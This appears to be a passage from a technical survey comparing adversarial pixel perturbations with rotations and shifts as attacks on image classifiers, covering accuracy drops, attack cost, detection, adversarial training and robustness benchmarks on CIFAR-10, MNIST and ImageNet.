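A small rotation can change an image by a very large L2 distance. For example, a 32 by 32 pixel image, the size used in CIFAR-10, could have a black left half and a white right half. Rotating it by 5 degrees about its centre tilts the edge between the halves, and the old and new edges enclose two triangles. Each triangle is 16 pixels high and 16 × tan 5°, or 1.4 pixels, wide, so together they cover about 22 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so about 67 values change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The L2 norm of the change is √67, or about 8.2. Interpolation softens the new edge and lowers this to about 7.2, while any blank corners would raise it.

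FGSM with ε = 8/255 changes the picture by an L2 norm of at most 8/255 × √3,072, or 1.74. To match the rotation's norm, FGSM would have to change every value by about 33/255, which would cover the picture in obvious noise. The sharp edge makes this an extreme example, but with half the contrast, the rotation's norm would still be 3.6, about twice that of FGSM.

Real pictures behave similarly. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) compared every image in the CIFAR-10 test set with a scaled, rotated and shifted copy. People would find each pair very similar, but none of the copies fell within the usual budgets for adversarial perturbations. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) plotted the L2 and L∞ norms for a handwritten digit against the distance it had moved. Both norms rose to large values, whereas an ideal measure would stay close to zero for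 small shifts. The L∞ norm could also differ between equal shifts in opposite directions.

At equal pixel distance, adversarial perturbations reduce accuracy far more than geometric transformations do. SuperDeepFool, the corrected version of DeepFool, fooled a CIFAR-10 network with perturbations whose median L2 norm was 0.09, about one-eightieth of the norm of the 5-degree rotation above. But this gap reflects the scale more than the classifier. A limit on pixel distance that keeps noise invisible rules out practically all rotations, and raising it enough to allow rotations also allows noise that ruins the picture.

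### What people notice

Visibility seems a fairer scale, since both kinds of change are supposed to leave the picture recognisable. But there is no formula for it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, states that no distance measure perfectly matches human perception. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) shows pictures that are all the same L2 distance from an original, though some look far more different from it than others.

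*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) attributes part of the mismatch between norms and human perception to the fact that norms count every pixel equally, although pixels on edges and in prominent regions matter more to people. A slight rotation moves all the edges together, so the picture looks the same but the norm of the change is large. A change concentrated on the important parts of a picture can have a small norm but make the picture look different.

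"Visible" can also mean two things. If a change must go unnoticed, a perturbation of 8/255 usually qualifies, but a rotation of 30 degrees doesn't, because the tilt is obvious. If a change only has to preserve the correct label, both qualify. Much of the literature on adversarial perturbations starts from the first requirement, while tests of rotation rely mostly on the second. Engstrom and colleagues limited their rotations and shifts to keep the pictures visually similar to the originals, but they also call visual similarity extraordinarily difficult to define.

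Whether a viewer notices a rotation also depends on what they can compare it with. Someone who sees a tilted photograph beside the original will spot a rotation of 5 degrees, but someone who sees only the tilted version may assume that the photographer held the camera crooked. Experimenters could ask people to pick out the altered picture, as Xiao and colleagues did for their pixel-by-pixel warps, and then compare rotations and perturbations that people detect equally often. Such experiments on FGSM and rotation are hard to find.

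### The attacker's knowledge and number of tries

An attacker without access to a network's gradients can compute a perturbation on a substitute network, and it may also fool the target. Mądry and colleagues measured how much transferring perturbations this way weakens FGSM against their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, with ε = 8.

| Network used to compute the perturbation | Accuracy of the target | Drop in points |
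|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 56.1% | 31.2 |
| A separately trained copy, also trained on PGD images | 67.0% | 20.3 |
| A copy with standard training | 85.6% | 1.7 |

An attacker with only a copy of the network that had standard training would have barely reduced its accuracy. Mądry and colleagues found that training on adversarial images helps a network resist transferred perturbations, so the attack would probably lose less power against a network with ordinary training.

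The drop in accuracy also depends on the choice of pixel attack. DeepFool does the most damage to a network whose gradients the attacker can read, but it may do almost none to a similar network, because it stops just past the first network's decision boundary and the second network's boundary is unlikely to be in exactly the same place. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested networks trained on flipped and otherwise transformed images. For several source networks, PGD images fooled the other networks about 41% to 77% of the time, while DeepFool images fooled them only about 1% to 5% of the time.

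Rotation attacks don't need gradients. On CIFAR-10, trying ten random combinations of rotation and shift cut accuracy to 20%. According to NIST, black-box pixel attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, but that can still be many times more than ten. Rotation is therefore probably the greater threat when the attacker sees only outputs and has very few tries.

With full access to the model, a pixel attack can take little computation. FGSM needs one gradient, which takes roughly as much computation as three ordinary predictions. Twenty steps of PGD take about as much as 60 predictions, while the full grid of rotations and shifts takes 775. Thorough pixel attacks can take far more. Wang and colleagues needed 5.4 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, to run AutoAttack on 1,000 images against one large model.

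*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* adds that a real attacker may not use either method, and that someone with a particular goal might prefer other attacks to a tiny perturbation, including some that involve no machine learning. A person trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter, for example, has no reason to keep the change invisible. Tilting the picture by 20 degrees may be the easiest option even if a perturbation would work more often.

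### Closely matched networks on CIFAR-10

The best available comparison combines two papers with three authors in common. Mądry and colleagues tested FGSM and PGD on a ResNet with standard training, and Engstrom and colleagues tested rotations and shifts on a ResNet of the same design. The networks labelled 92.7% and 92.6% of unchanged images correctly.

| Change | Search for each image | Accuracy | Drop in points |
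|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 8 | one gradient | 27.5% | 65.2 |
| PGD, ε = 8 | many gradients | 0.8% | 91.9 |
| Random rotation | none | 75.4% | 17.3 |
| Worst rotation | 31 angles | 24.7% | 67.9 |
| Random rotation and shift | none | 60.9% | 31.7 |
| Worst of 10 rotations and shifts | 10 tries | 20.1% | 72.5 |
| Worst rotation and shift | 775 combinations | 2.8% | 89.8 |

Each pixel value could change by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Rotations were at most 30 degrees and shifts at most 3 pixels, in either direction. The PGD attack probably took 20 steps, since Mądry and colleagues' result for their PGD-trained network in the same set of tests matches the result they report separately for 20 steps.

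When the attacker searches thoroughly, the two kinds of change lower accuracy by almost the same amount. PGD's drop is about 2 points larger than that of the worst rotation and shift, but this difference means little because both attacks bring accuracy nearly as low as it can go.

FGSM and the worst rotation also cause nearly equal drops, at 65.2 and 67.9 points. FGSM is a weak, one-step search over pixel changes, while the search over angles is almost complete, so the near tie doesn't show that rotation is inherently as harmful as pixel changes. Someone who tests a network with FGSM alone could easily conclude that rotations are the bigger problem.

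The comparison is clearer for random changes, where geometric transformations are very likely more damaging than pixel changes at these budgets. A random rotation lowered accuracy by 17 points, and adding a random shift increased the drop to 32. Neither paper includes a random pixel change of size 8 on these networks, but it would probably lower accuracy much less, because random signs typically move a linear score for a CIFAR-10 image only about 1/55 as far as FGSM's chosen signs.

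The networks in the table were trained separately, although their designs match and their accuracy on unchanged images differs by only 0.1 points. Training the same design twice can give somewhat different results under attack. Widening the network barely changed the comparison. Mądry and colleagues' network with ten times as many filters in most layers scored 95.2% on unchanged images, 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under PGD, a drop of 62.5 points for FGSM and 91.7 for PGD.

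### How ten tries reverse the ranking

Whether FGSM or rotation lowers accuracy more on these networks depends on how many random rotations and shifts are tried. Accuracy was 27.5% under FGSM, 60.9% with one random rotation and shift, and 20.1% with ten random tries. The pixel budget and the permitted range of rotations and shifts were the same in both comparisons.

The two published figures are enough to estimate how many tries it takes to lower accuracy more than FGSM does. If every image had the same 60.9% chance of being classified correctly on each try, 37.1% of images (0.609²) would be classified correctly on both of two tries. Some images are easier to misclassify than others, which can only raise that figure, so two tries aren't enough.

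An upper limit follows from the order in which images fail. The easiest images tend to fail first, so each new try fools a smaller share of the remaining images than the one before. Between the first try and the tenth, accuracy fell by an average factor of 0.884 per try:

0.609 × 0.884⁹ ≈ 0.201.

The early tries must have cut accuracy by at least this average proportion. After eight tries, accuracy was therefore at most 0.609 × 0.884⁷, or 25.7%, which is below the 27.5% under FGSM. If the tries are independent and we ignore sampling error, accuracy falls below the FGSM figure somewhere between the third try and the eighth.

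Changing ε can also reverse the ranking. With pixel values from 0 to 1, FGSM lowered the accuracy of Sen and colleagues' small MNIST network by 11 points at ε = 0.1 and by 43 points at ε = 0.2. The worst rotation of up to 30 degrees lowered the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' MNIST network by 28 points, so rotation looks worse than FGSM only at the smaller ε. These networks were not matched, but the same reversal can happen with any pair of attacks. An attack with zero budget causes no drop, and the drop grows with the budget, so an experimenter can usually find an ε at which the two drops are equal.

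The full combination of rotation and shift lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by 73 points. FGSM at ε = 0.3 lowered accuracy by 93 points on Mądry and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network, but by only 70 points on Sen and colleagues' network. Whether FGSM causes a larger drop than the worst rotation and shift on MNIST therefore depends on which of these two ordinary networks it attacks.

### ImageNet

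On ImageNet, the closest match is between Kurakin and colleagues' Inception v3 and Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50. The networks differ in design but have similar accuracy on unchanged images (78.4% for Inception v3 and 76.0% for ResNet-50).

| Change | Network | Accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε from 2 to 32 | Inception v3 | about 31–37% | 41–47 |
| Repeated small steps towards the least likely class, ε = 8 | Inception v3 | 1.8% | 76.6 |
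| Random rotation | ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 8.1 |
| Worst rotation | ResNet-50 | 45.0% | 31.0 |
| Worst of 10 rotations and shifts | ResNet-50 | 47.8% | 28.1 |
| Worst rotation and shift | ResNet-50 | 31.4% | 44.5 |

FGSM again did about as much damage as the worst rotation and shift. But the stronger pixel attack did clearly more damage at these budgets. It left almost no images correctly labelled, while the full search of rotations and shifts left nearly a third.

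FGSM may also reduce accuracy more on other networks than it did on Inception v3. In the tests by Sen and Dasgupta and by Sen, Sen and Chatterjee, a change of about 1/255 lowered the accuracy of each of six pretrained networks by more than 60 points, a much larger drop than the worst rotation and shift caused in the ResNet-50.

Even with Engstrom and colleagues' black canvas, the worst rotation and shift lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 58 points, well short of the 77-point drop from the stronger pixel attack. A finer grid of shifts would probably narrow this gap.

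Training with random crops gave the ResNet-50 some protection, which may partly explain the difference from CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 training also includes random crops, but removing them made little difference because accuracy was already near zero. Differences in image size and grid spacing could also contribute.

### Six gradient attacks on four datasets

Some studies test many attacks together but don't compare adversarial perturbations with geometric transformations. For example, *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Podder and Ghosh, 2024) tested six gradient attacks, but no rotations or distortions, and concluded that DeepFool was the most effective at causing errors.

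The six attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), the basic iterative method, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which tries to change as few pixels as possible. Podder and Ghosh trained small networks for five passes through the data and attacked them with the ART library. Although the paper's title refers to convolutional networks, the network they describe for MNIST has one hidden layer of 128 units and no convolutional layers.

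They also measured image quality with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is lower when the altered picture differs more from the original. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical change to a value (the square root of the average squared change) is 10^(−PSNR/20). The last column of the table uses this formula. The accuracy figures match the MNIST results elsewhere in the paper.

| Attack | Accuracy | PSNR | Typical change to a value |
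|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10% | 22.5 | 0.075 |
| Basic iterative method | 2% | 22.6 | 0.075 |
| JSMA | 7.5% | 23.6 | 0.066 |
| PGD | 1.4% | 13.5 | 0.21 |
| DeepFool | 1.0% | 2.6 | 0.74 |
| C&W | 97.7% | 13.4 | 0.21 |

DeepFool's typical change of 0.74 is larger than any change made by replacing a picture with uniform mid-grey, which would alter no pixel value by more than 0.5. DeepFool is supposed to find the smallest change that flips the label, so either the attack or the quality measurement went badly wrong. The 1% accuracy therefore can't count as evidence that a small perturbation defeats the network.

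The comparison between PGD and FGSM is also unfair. PGD's typical change was 0.21, so its budget must have been at least twice FGSM's budget of 0.1. The basic iterative method made changes of about the same size as FGSM but left 2% accuracy instead of 10%, which is better evidence that several small steps do more damage than one large step.

After the C&W attack, accuracy was still 97.7% and loss was 0.074, about what an unattacked MNIST network would achieve. Yet the image-quality figures for C&W are almost identical to those for PGD. The attack may have failed, or some figures may have come from the wrong set of images.

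For FGSM with ε = 0.1, Podder and Ghosh reported accuracies of 10% on MNIST, 12% on CIFAR-10, 4% on CIFAR-100 and 19% on Fashion-MNIST. These results may not all reflect the same limit on perturbation size. If no pixel value changes by more than 0.1, the PSNR can't fall below 20 dB, but it was 18.6 dB on CIFAR-10, 9.0 dB on CIFAR-100 and 4.3 dB on Fashion-MNIST.

Podder and Ghosh then adjusted the networks and raised accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 19% to 59.7%. They reduced ε from 0.1 to 0.01 at the same time, so much of the improvement may come from the weaker attack. Their tests show that simple networks are vulnerable to gradient attacks, but don't reliably rank those attacks.

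### Both kinds of change on one classifier

Few studies report comparable accuracy figures for the same classifier under both an adversarial attack (FGSM or DeepFool) and a rotation or distortion. Engstrom and colleagues came closest by running PGD at several values of ε on the same networks they tested with rotations and shifts, but they presented the PGD results only as graphs. The best exact figures for CIFAR-10 therefore still come from separate, roughly matched networks.

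More recent work has covered both subjects but has not compared them on the same network. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* reports FGSM and PGD attacks on a ResNet-50 trained to classify ethnicity, but its work on rotation concerns vision-language models. Sehwag and colleagues compared geometric changes with noise, blur and weather effects on one network, but the noise was random rather than computed from gradients.

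Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, showed four pretrained networks mislabelling example photographs after spatial distortion and after adversarial attacks. A few examples can show that both kinds of failure exist, but they can't show which is more common. The paper gives accuracy figures only for the pixel attacks. Gupta and Passerone tested ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, on ten ImageNet classes with an L∞ budget of 0.1:

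| Attack | Accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – |
| FGSM | 89.4% | 10.6 |
| PGD | 8.4% | 91.6 |

Gupta and Passerone call this budget small, but if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, it was about three times the usual 8/255. Even so, FGSM failed to produce most of the errors that PGD produced, which also makes it a weak attack to compare with rotation. In Jiao and colleagues' 2026 tests on the full ImageNet task, rotations of 15 to 45 degrees lowered the smaller ConvNeXt-B's accuracy by an average of 8.4 points, only slightly less than the drop FGSM caused in ConvNeXt-L. That looks minor next to the drop from PGD. The comparison is loose because Gupta and Passerone used a small, easy group of classes, while Jiao and colleagues used a thousand classes and didn't search for the worst angle.

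An attacker's access to the network still makes a large difference for newer models. Gupta and Passerone used PGD images computed on ConvNeXt to attack a classifier built on ImageBind, a Meta network that processes pictures, sound and other kinds of data. Accuracy fell from 100% to 74.8%, a drop of 25.2 points, compared with 91.6 points when PGD used the target's own gradients.

Other 2026 results confirm that pixel attacks still damage pretrained networks, but they can't show whether rotation lowers accuracy more. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) attacked ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and SVHN with FGSM, PGD and random noise. ResNet's minimum accuracy under attack ranged from 6.5% to 65.1% across the attacks and datasets, and DenseNet's from 4.8% to 33.2%. Because ResNet's figures alone vary tenfold, almost any drop from a rotation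 could look large or small, depending on which figure it is compared with.

*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) used 12 adversarial attacks to test DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, and a new transformer that processes selected parts of each image. Under the FGSM attack, DeiT-S correctly classified 24.4% of images from a tinted, 100-class version of ImageNet, while the new transformer correctly classified 28.6% to 33.0%, depending on its settings.

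The closest recent geometric counterpart is Michaeli and Soudry's search for the worst cyclic shift, which lowered the accuracy of their two vision transformers by 11 and 20 points. Searching over rotations and shifts together would probably lower these transformers' accuracy further. In Engstrom and colleagues' older ImageNet tests, accuracy fell 16 points under the worst shift and 45 points under the worst combination of rotation and shift.

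## Do the two kinds of change add up, and does one defence cover both?

An attacker can rotate a picture and then compute an adversarial perturbation for the rotated version. The combined damage is roughly the sum of what each change does alone. But shifting or rotating a picture after the attacker has perturbed it often restores the correct label. Training a classifier to resist one kind of change usually gives it little protection against the other.

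### Rotating first, then changing the pixels

Engstrom and colleagues rotated and shifted images, then ran PGD on the results. They tried random transformations and also searched a grid of rotations and shifts for the one that did the most damage when combined with PGD. Their graphs show that, across a range of pixel budgets, accuracy fell by roughly the sum of the drops caused by the transformation alone and by PGD alone.

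Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly, a small pixel budget causes 20 errors, and a small range of rotations causes 30. If both changes fooled the same images, using them together might still cause only 30 errors. If their effects were independent, 56 images (100 × 0.8 × 0.7) would still be labelled correctly, leaving 44 errors. For the damage to be additive, with 50 errors, the two changes would have to fool mostly different images, or together fool some images that withstand each one alone.

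The combined loss in accuracy can't exceed the classifier's original accuracy. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in the previous section, PGD and the worst rotation and shift each lowered accuracy by about 90 points, so combining them could lower it little further. The losses can add up only when the changes are smaller or the network has some resistance to them.

The combined search also takes a lot of computation. Running 20 steps of PGD at each of the 775 grid points would require 15,500 gradient computations per image.

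### Changing the pixels first, then moving the picture

Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to know whether adversarial perturbations survive a scanner or a camera. They took 10,000 MNIST digits that a small convolutional network mislabelled after FGSM perturbation, altered them slightly, and classified them again. The table shows the network's accuracy on these digits and on ordinary ones.

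| Change after the attack | Attacked digits | Ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.0% |
| Added noise | 28.4% | 99.0% |
| Slight blur | 58.6% | 98.7% |
| Shift by one pixel | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Crop to 27 by 27 pixels and enlarge | 78.3% | 98.4% |
| All four | 79.7% | 97.7% |
| Five crops, with predictions added up | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Conversion to pure black and white | 99.2% | 98.8% |

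Conversion to black and white works so well because the digits were already almost black and white. If FGSM raises a black pixel to 64, rounding to the nearer extreme makes it black again. Rounding would not restore a colour photograph this way, because its original pixels take many values between the extremes.

In a smaller experiment, Graese and colleagues applied the four slight changes together to 15,000 attacked ImageNet images. GoogLeNet then labelled 63% of them correctly and had the right class in its top five for 90%.

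These attacks were easy to undo. For the MNIST digits, the attacker had raised ε only until the label changed, so the images lay just past the decision boundary and a small disturbance could push them back across it.

With a linear classifier, shifting an image can reverse the effect of a perturbation. Suppose the classifier scores the correct class by multiplying a row of four pixels by the weights 3, −2, 1 and −4 and adding the results. With ε = 1, FGSM changes the pixels by −1, +1, −1 and +1, which lowers the score by 3 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 10. Shifting the perturbed image one pixel to the right turns the perturbation into 0, −1, +1 and −1, which raises the score by 2 + 1 + 4 = 7. This case is extreme because the weights alternate in sign. With less regular weights, the contributions would mostly cancel, as they do for random noise.

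Interpolation weakens a perturbation further, because it blurs fine patterns more than the larger shapes in the picture.

A one-pixel shift corrected the network's labels for 65% of the attacked digits, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by 4 points. The repair depends partly on the same weakness that lets shifts cause errors. A network that was fully invariant to shifts would give the attacked image the same wrong label after the shift, apart from edge effects.

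### Why the two results agree

Write T for the transformation. Engstrom and colleagues' attacker transforms the image first and then looks for the perturbation η that maximises

J(θ, T(x) + η, y).

PGD computed the perturbation for the exact image that the classifier receives. In Graese and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the attacker chooses η to maximise the loss on the untransformed image, J(θ, x + η, y), but the classifier receives the transformed image, T(x + η).

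An attacker who expects a transformation can plan for it by sampling K likely ones and maximising the average loss over all of them:

(1/K) × [J(θ, T₁(x + η), y) + … + J(θ, T_K(x + η), y)].

This takes K gradients per step instead of one, and the perturbation may have to be larger to work in every position, but it can succeed. *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues, 2019) mentions a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle regardless of the camera angle.

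The turtle also weakens an argument that Graese and colleagues made about driverless cars. They imagined a camera that photographs an altered traffic sign 30 times in a second, with each frame having a 90% chance of a correct label, and put the chance of 15 wrong frames at about one in a million. Their formula gives about one in six million, but the larger problem is that they assumed the frames fail independently. A perturbation that works from every angle can fool the classifier in all 30 frames. Graese and colleagues also acknowledged that a camera offers no protection when the attacker submits the image file directly, for example to get past an image filter.

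### Detecting an attack with small rotations

Mekala and colleagues used this instability to detect attacked images. Their test doesn't need the correct label:

1. Classify the image and record the confidence in the predicted label.
2. Rotate the image by 0.5 degrees, then 1 degree, and so on up to 30 degrees, and record how far the confidence in that label moves each time.
3. Compare each movement with a cutoff for that angle, which is the average movement for clean images plus 1.5 standard deviations.
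4. Flag the image if any of the 60 movements exceeds its cutoff.

One experiment used FGSM with ε = 0.01 to attack a ResNet-34 that recognised 15 classes, mostly ships, aircraft and military vehicles. Rotating a clean image by half a degree changed the classifier's confidence by 0.5 points on average, while the same rotation changed it by 33 points for an attacked image. In one example, confidence in "submarine" fell from about 73% to 13%, and the label changed to "carrier ship".

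Shearing, shrinking or shifting the image worked better than rotating it. The table shows the results on 2,000 new images.

| Transformation | Attacked images identified | Clean images identified |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 79.3% | 97% |
| Scaling | 85.3% | 100% |
| Shear | 90.0% | 100% |
| Shift | 93.7% | 100% |

The perfect scores on clean images are surprising, because the stated rule would have flagged at least one of the clean images that Mekala and colleagues used to set the cutoffs. For a 1-degree shear, the rule gives a cutoff of about 5.6 points, and that image moved by 27.4 points.

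Even a 3% false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 images contain an adversarial perturbation, the rotation test would catch about 79 of them but also flag about 3,000 clean images, so only one in 39 flagged images would be a real attack.

The more serious objection is that an attacker who knows about the test can allow for it. The attacker can include the same 60 rotations in the averaged loss above, so that the classifier's confidence in the wrong label stays steady as the image turns. Mekala and colleagues tested only FGSM, which they computed without regard to the detector, and left DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack for later work. The original DeepFool would probably be easy to catch, since its images sit close to a decision boundary, but an attack designed to stay stable under rotation would be much harder to detect.

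### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training tries to make the classifier itself more robust. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss after an attack:

min over θ of the average of [ max over η of J(θ, x + η, y) ], with ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε.

The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, which PGD solves approximately, and the defender's is the outer minimum. Each training step perturbs the current batch of images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The next step needs new perturbations because the weights have changed.

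The same formula covers rotations and shifts if the inner maximum runs over angles and distances instead of pixel changes. A full grid search at every training step would be far too slow, and gradient search is unreliable for rotations. Engstrom and colleagues therefore drew ten random transformations of each image and trained on the one with the highest loss. Each step takes ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, so training is about six times as slow.

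Worst-of-10 training uses whichever of ten randomly transformed versions of an image has the highest loss, while ordinary data augmentation uses one random transformation at a time. If nine of the ten versions have a loss of 0.1 and the tenth has a loss of 3, random augmentation has a one-in-ten chance of training on the tenth, whereas worst-of-10 training always uses it.

The table shows accuracy under the worst rotation and shift for four kinds of training, with accuracy on unchanged images in brackets.

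| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0% (99.3%) | 2.8% (92.6%) | 31.4% (76.0%) |
| On L∞ perturbations from PGD | 1.2% (98.7%) | 6.0% (80.2%) | – |
| On random rotations and shifts | 95.8% (99.5%) | 58.9% (90.0%) | 32.9% (66.0%) |
| On the worst of ten rotations and shifts | 97.3% (99.5%) | 69.2% (91.3%) | 52.8% (76.1%) |

Random augmentation almost solved the problem on MNIST but barely helped on ImageNet, where it also lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs by 10 points. Worst-of-10 training raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet by 21 points without lowering ordinary accuracy, but the worst rotation and shift still lowered that network's accuracy by 23 points.

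Engstrom and colleagues improved worst-case accuracy further by adding a vote. The classifier labels several random versions of each image, rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image size, and chooses the most common label. Together, worst-of-10 training and voting raised worst-case accuracy to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10, voting raised an ordinary network's worst-case accuracy only from 2.8% to 7.9%, and lowered its accuracy on unchanged images from 92.6% to 80.4%.

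The protection can be narrow even within one kind of change. Engstrom and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on images where the corners left empty by rotation were filled with black, then tested them on images with mirrored filling. Accuracy dropped significantly, as it did when they swapped the two fillings. Training on a random mixture of both fixed this.

### How pixel defences change the ranking

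Training on adversarial perturbations gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, accuracy under the worst shift fell from 89.8% with standard training to 34.1% with training on PGD images, while accuracy under the worst rotation hardly changed (71.0% and 72.0%). On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised worst-case accuracy under combined rotation and shift by 3 points over standard training, but lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 12 points.

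Once a classifier has a good defence against pixel changes, the ranking of the two attacks reverses and rotation is clearly the bigger threat. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network still labelled 89.3% of digits correctly under their strongest PGD attack in the earlier comparison, with ε = 0.3. Engstrom and colleagues' similar network labelled only 1.2% correctly under the worst rotation and shift. On CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD lowered a PGD-trained network's accuracy by 41.5 points, while the worst rotation and shift lowered a similar network's accuracy by 74. The networks in each pair are not identical, but that doesn't explain gaps this large.

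### Training on changes that do equal damage

To test fairly whether protection carries over from one kind of change to another, researchers must decide how strong to make each change during training. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, adjusted the strengths until every change lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 points. They then trained ResNet-152 networks on one kind of change at a time and tested them on the others. They used the basic iterative method to create the adversarial perturbations. The six natural changes were elastic warps, a wave-shaped warp, a dark blot over part of the picture, random noise, blur and faded colours.

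In *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Gulshad and Smeulders (2021) reported how much each change had to alter the pixels of CIFAR-10 images to cause that drop. They reported this as mean squared error, whose square root is the typical change to a pixel value, apparently on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Change | Mean squared error | Typical change to a value |
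|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Random noise | 11.8 | 3.4 |
| Blur | 18.2 | 4.3 |
| Elastic warp | 54.3 | 7.4 |
| Dark blot | 199.7 | 14.1 |
| Faded colours | 269.7 | 16.4 |
| Wave warp | 602.6 | 24.5 |

For the same loss of accuracy, the elastic warp changed a typical pixel value about 50 times as much as the adversarial perturbation did, and the wave about 170 times as much. This is the same gap in pixel distance as in the previous section, measured here by holding the loss of accuracy fixed and comparing the sizes of the changes.

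In the 2020 experiments, training on elastic warps, waves or blots helped against both kinds of change. All six kinds of natural training improved accuracy on adversarial images. Networks for recognising birds and cars recovered all 10 points, and networks trained on two larger image datasets recovered all but 2 or 3. Among the natural changes, though, training on elastic warps didn't help against random noise, and on CIFAR-10 it didn't help against waves either, even though the two warps look alike.

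In the other direction, adversarial training made the networks worse on natural changes, and in some cases the 10-point drop doubled. Its results were slightly better in the 2021 experiments. It helped against the blots on CIFAR-10, and against all the natural changes on STL-10, another collection with ten broad classes. It still failed on collections with many similar classes, such as species of birds.

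Gulshad and Smeulders also trained a CIFAR-10 network on elastic warps, blots, noise and faded colours together. Its accuracy on elastic warps was 3.1 points below the ordinary network's accuracy on clean images. On waves, which were not in its training data, it was 5.1 points below that baseline. On adversarial images it was 1.4 points above the baseline and a quarter of a point below the new network's own accuracy on clean images.

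That last result looks suspiciously good. The perturbation lowered one network's accuracy by 10 points and the other's by only a quarter of a point, perhaps because it was computed for the first. If Gulshad and Smeulders did not recompute the attack on the retrained network, they measured resistance to transferred perturbations, which is much easier to achieve. The attack was also tiny, with a typical change of 0.14 against the usual budget of 8, so the experiment can't show that training on warps protects a network at 8/255.

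### Is there an unavoidable trade-off?

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that, for one artificial task, a classifier that resists L∞ perturbations well can't also resist small rotations and shifts well. The task has two classes, and each image is a grid of pixels in which one pixel carries strong evidence about the class and each of the others carries a little.

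Suppose the strong pixel has an average value of +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and each weak pixel averages +0.1 or −0.1. An attacker with ε = 0.2 can turn every weak +0.1 into −0.1, so a classifier that adds up the weak pixels gets the wrong answer. The strong pixel falls only from 1 to 0.8, so the classifier should rely on it to resist L∞ perturbations.

A shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction can leave that pixel in any of 7 × 7 = 49 positions, hidden among the weak ones. A classifier can avoid this problem by ignoring all 49 positions and using only the weak pixels elsewhere, whose order doesn't matter. But an L∞ attacker can overturn those weak pixels, so defending against shifts this way leaves the classifier vulnerable to L∞ attacks.

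Engstrom and colleagues' MNIST result fits this account, since training on PGD images made the network much more vulnerable to shifts. Photographs are more complex, though, and a real object has many features that could survive both a small pixel change and a shift. The proof shows that a conflict is possible, but not how severe it is for real images. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also treats robustness to pixel changes and robustness to shifts as goals to balance.

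Gulshad and colleagues' findings don't necessarily contradict the proof. They trained and tested on random warps, whereas the proof concerns the worst shift for each image. Their pixel attack was also very weak. A classifier could improve against both of those mild tests and still face a trade-off under stronger attacks.

### The best defended networks

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, shows how far pixel defences have come. For each network it gives accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. As of April 2026, the ranking for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 included these networks:

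| Network | Unchanged images | Best known attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry, from 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 20.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues' defence | 87.1% | 44.0% | 43.1 |
| Standard training | 94.8% | 0.0% | 94.8 |

The top network in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images, or 6,000 for each real training image. None of the ranking's entries is newer than 2024. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the top network classified 75.2% of images correctly when they were unchanged and 42.7% under attack.

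Attacks tailored to a particular defence can still lower these figures. The second-ranked CIFAR-10 network scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a version of Auto-PGD adapted to its design cut this to 73.1%. Another defence fell from 18.5% under AutoAttack to 7.4% under further attacks. RobustBench treats its standard test and adapted attacks as complementary, because adapted attacks are more revealing but take a long time to design.

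The ranking doesn't cover rotations or shifts, so the top network might do as badly under them as the older PGD-trained ones did. Engstrom and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, which used worst-of-10 training and voting, fell 12 points under the worst rotation and shift, from 93.4% to 81.5%. With the best defence against each kind of change, rotations and shifts therefore cause a smaller drop than pixel changes, but no single network is known to match both results.

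### Robust CLIP on difficult photographs

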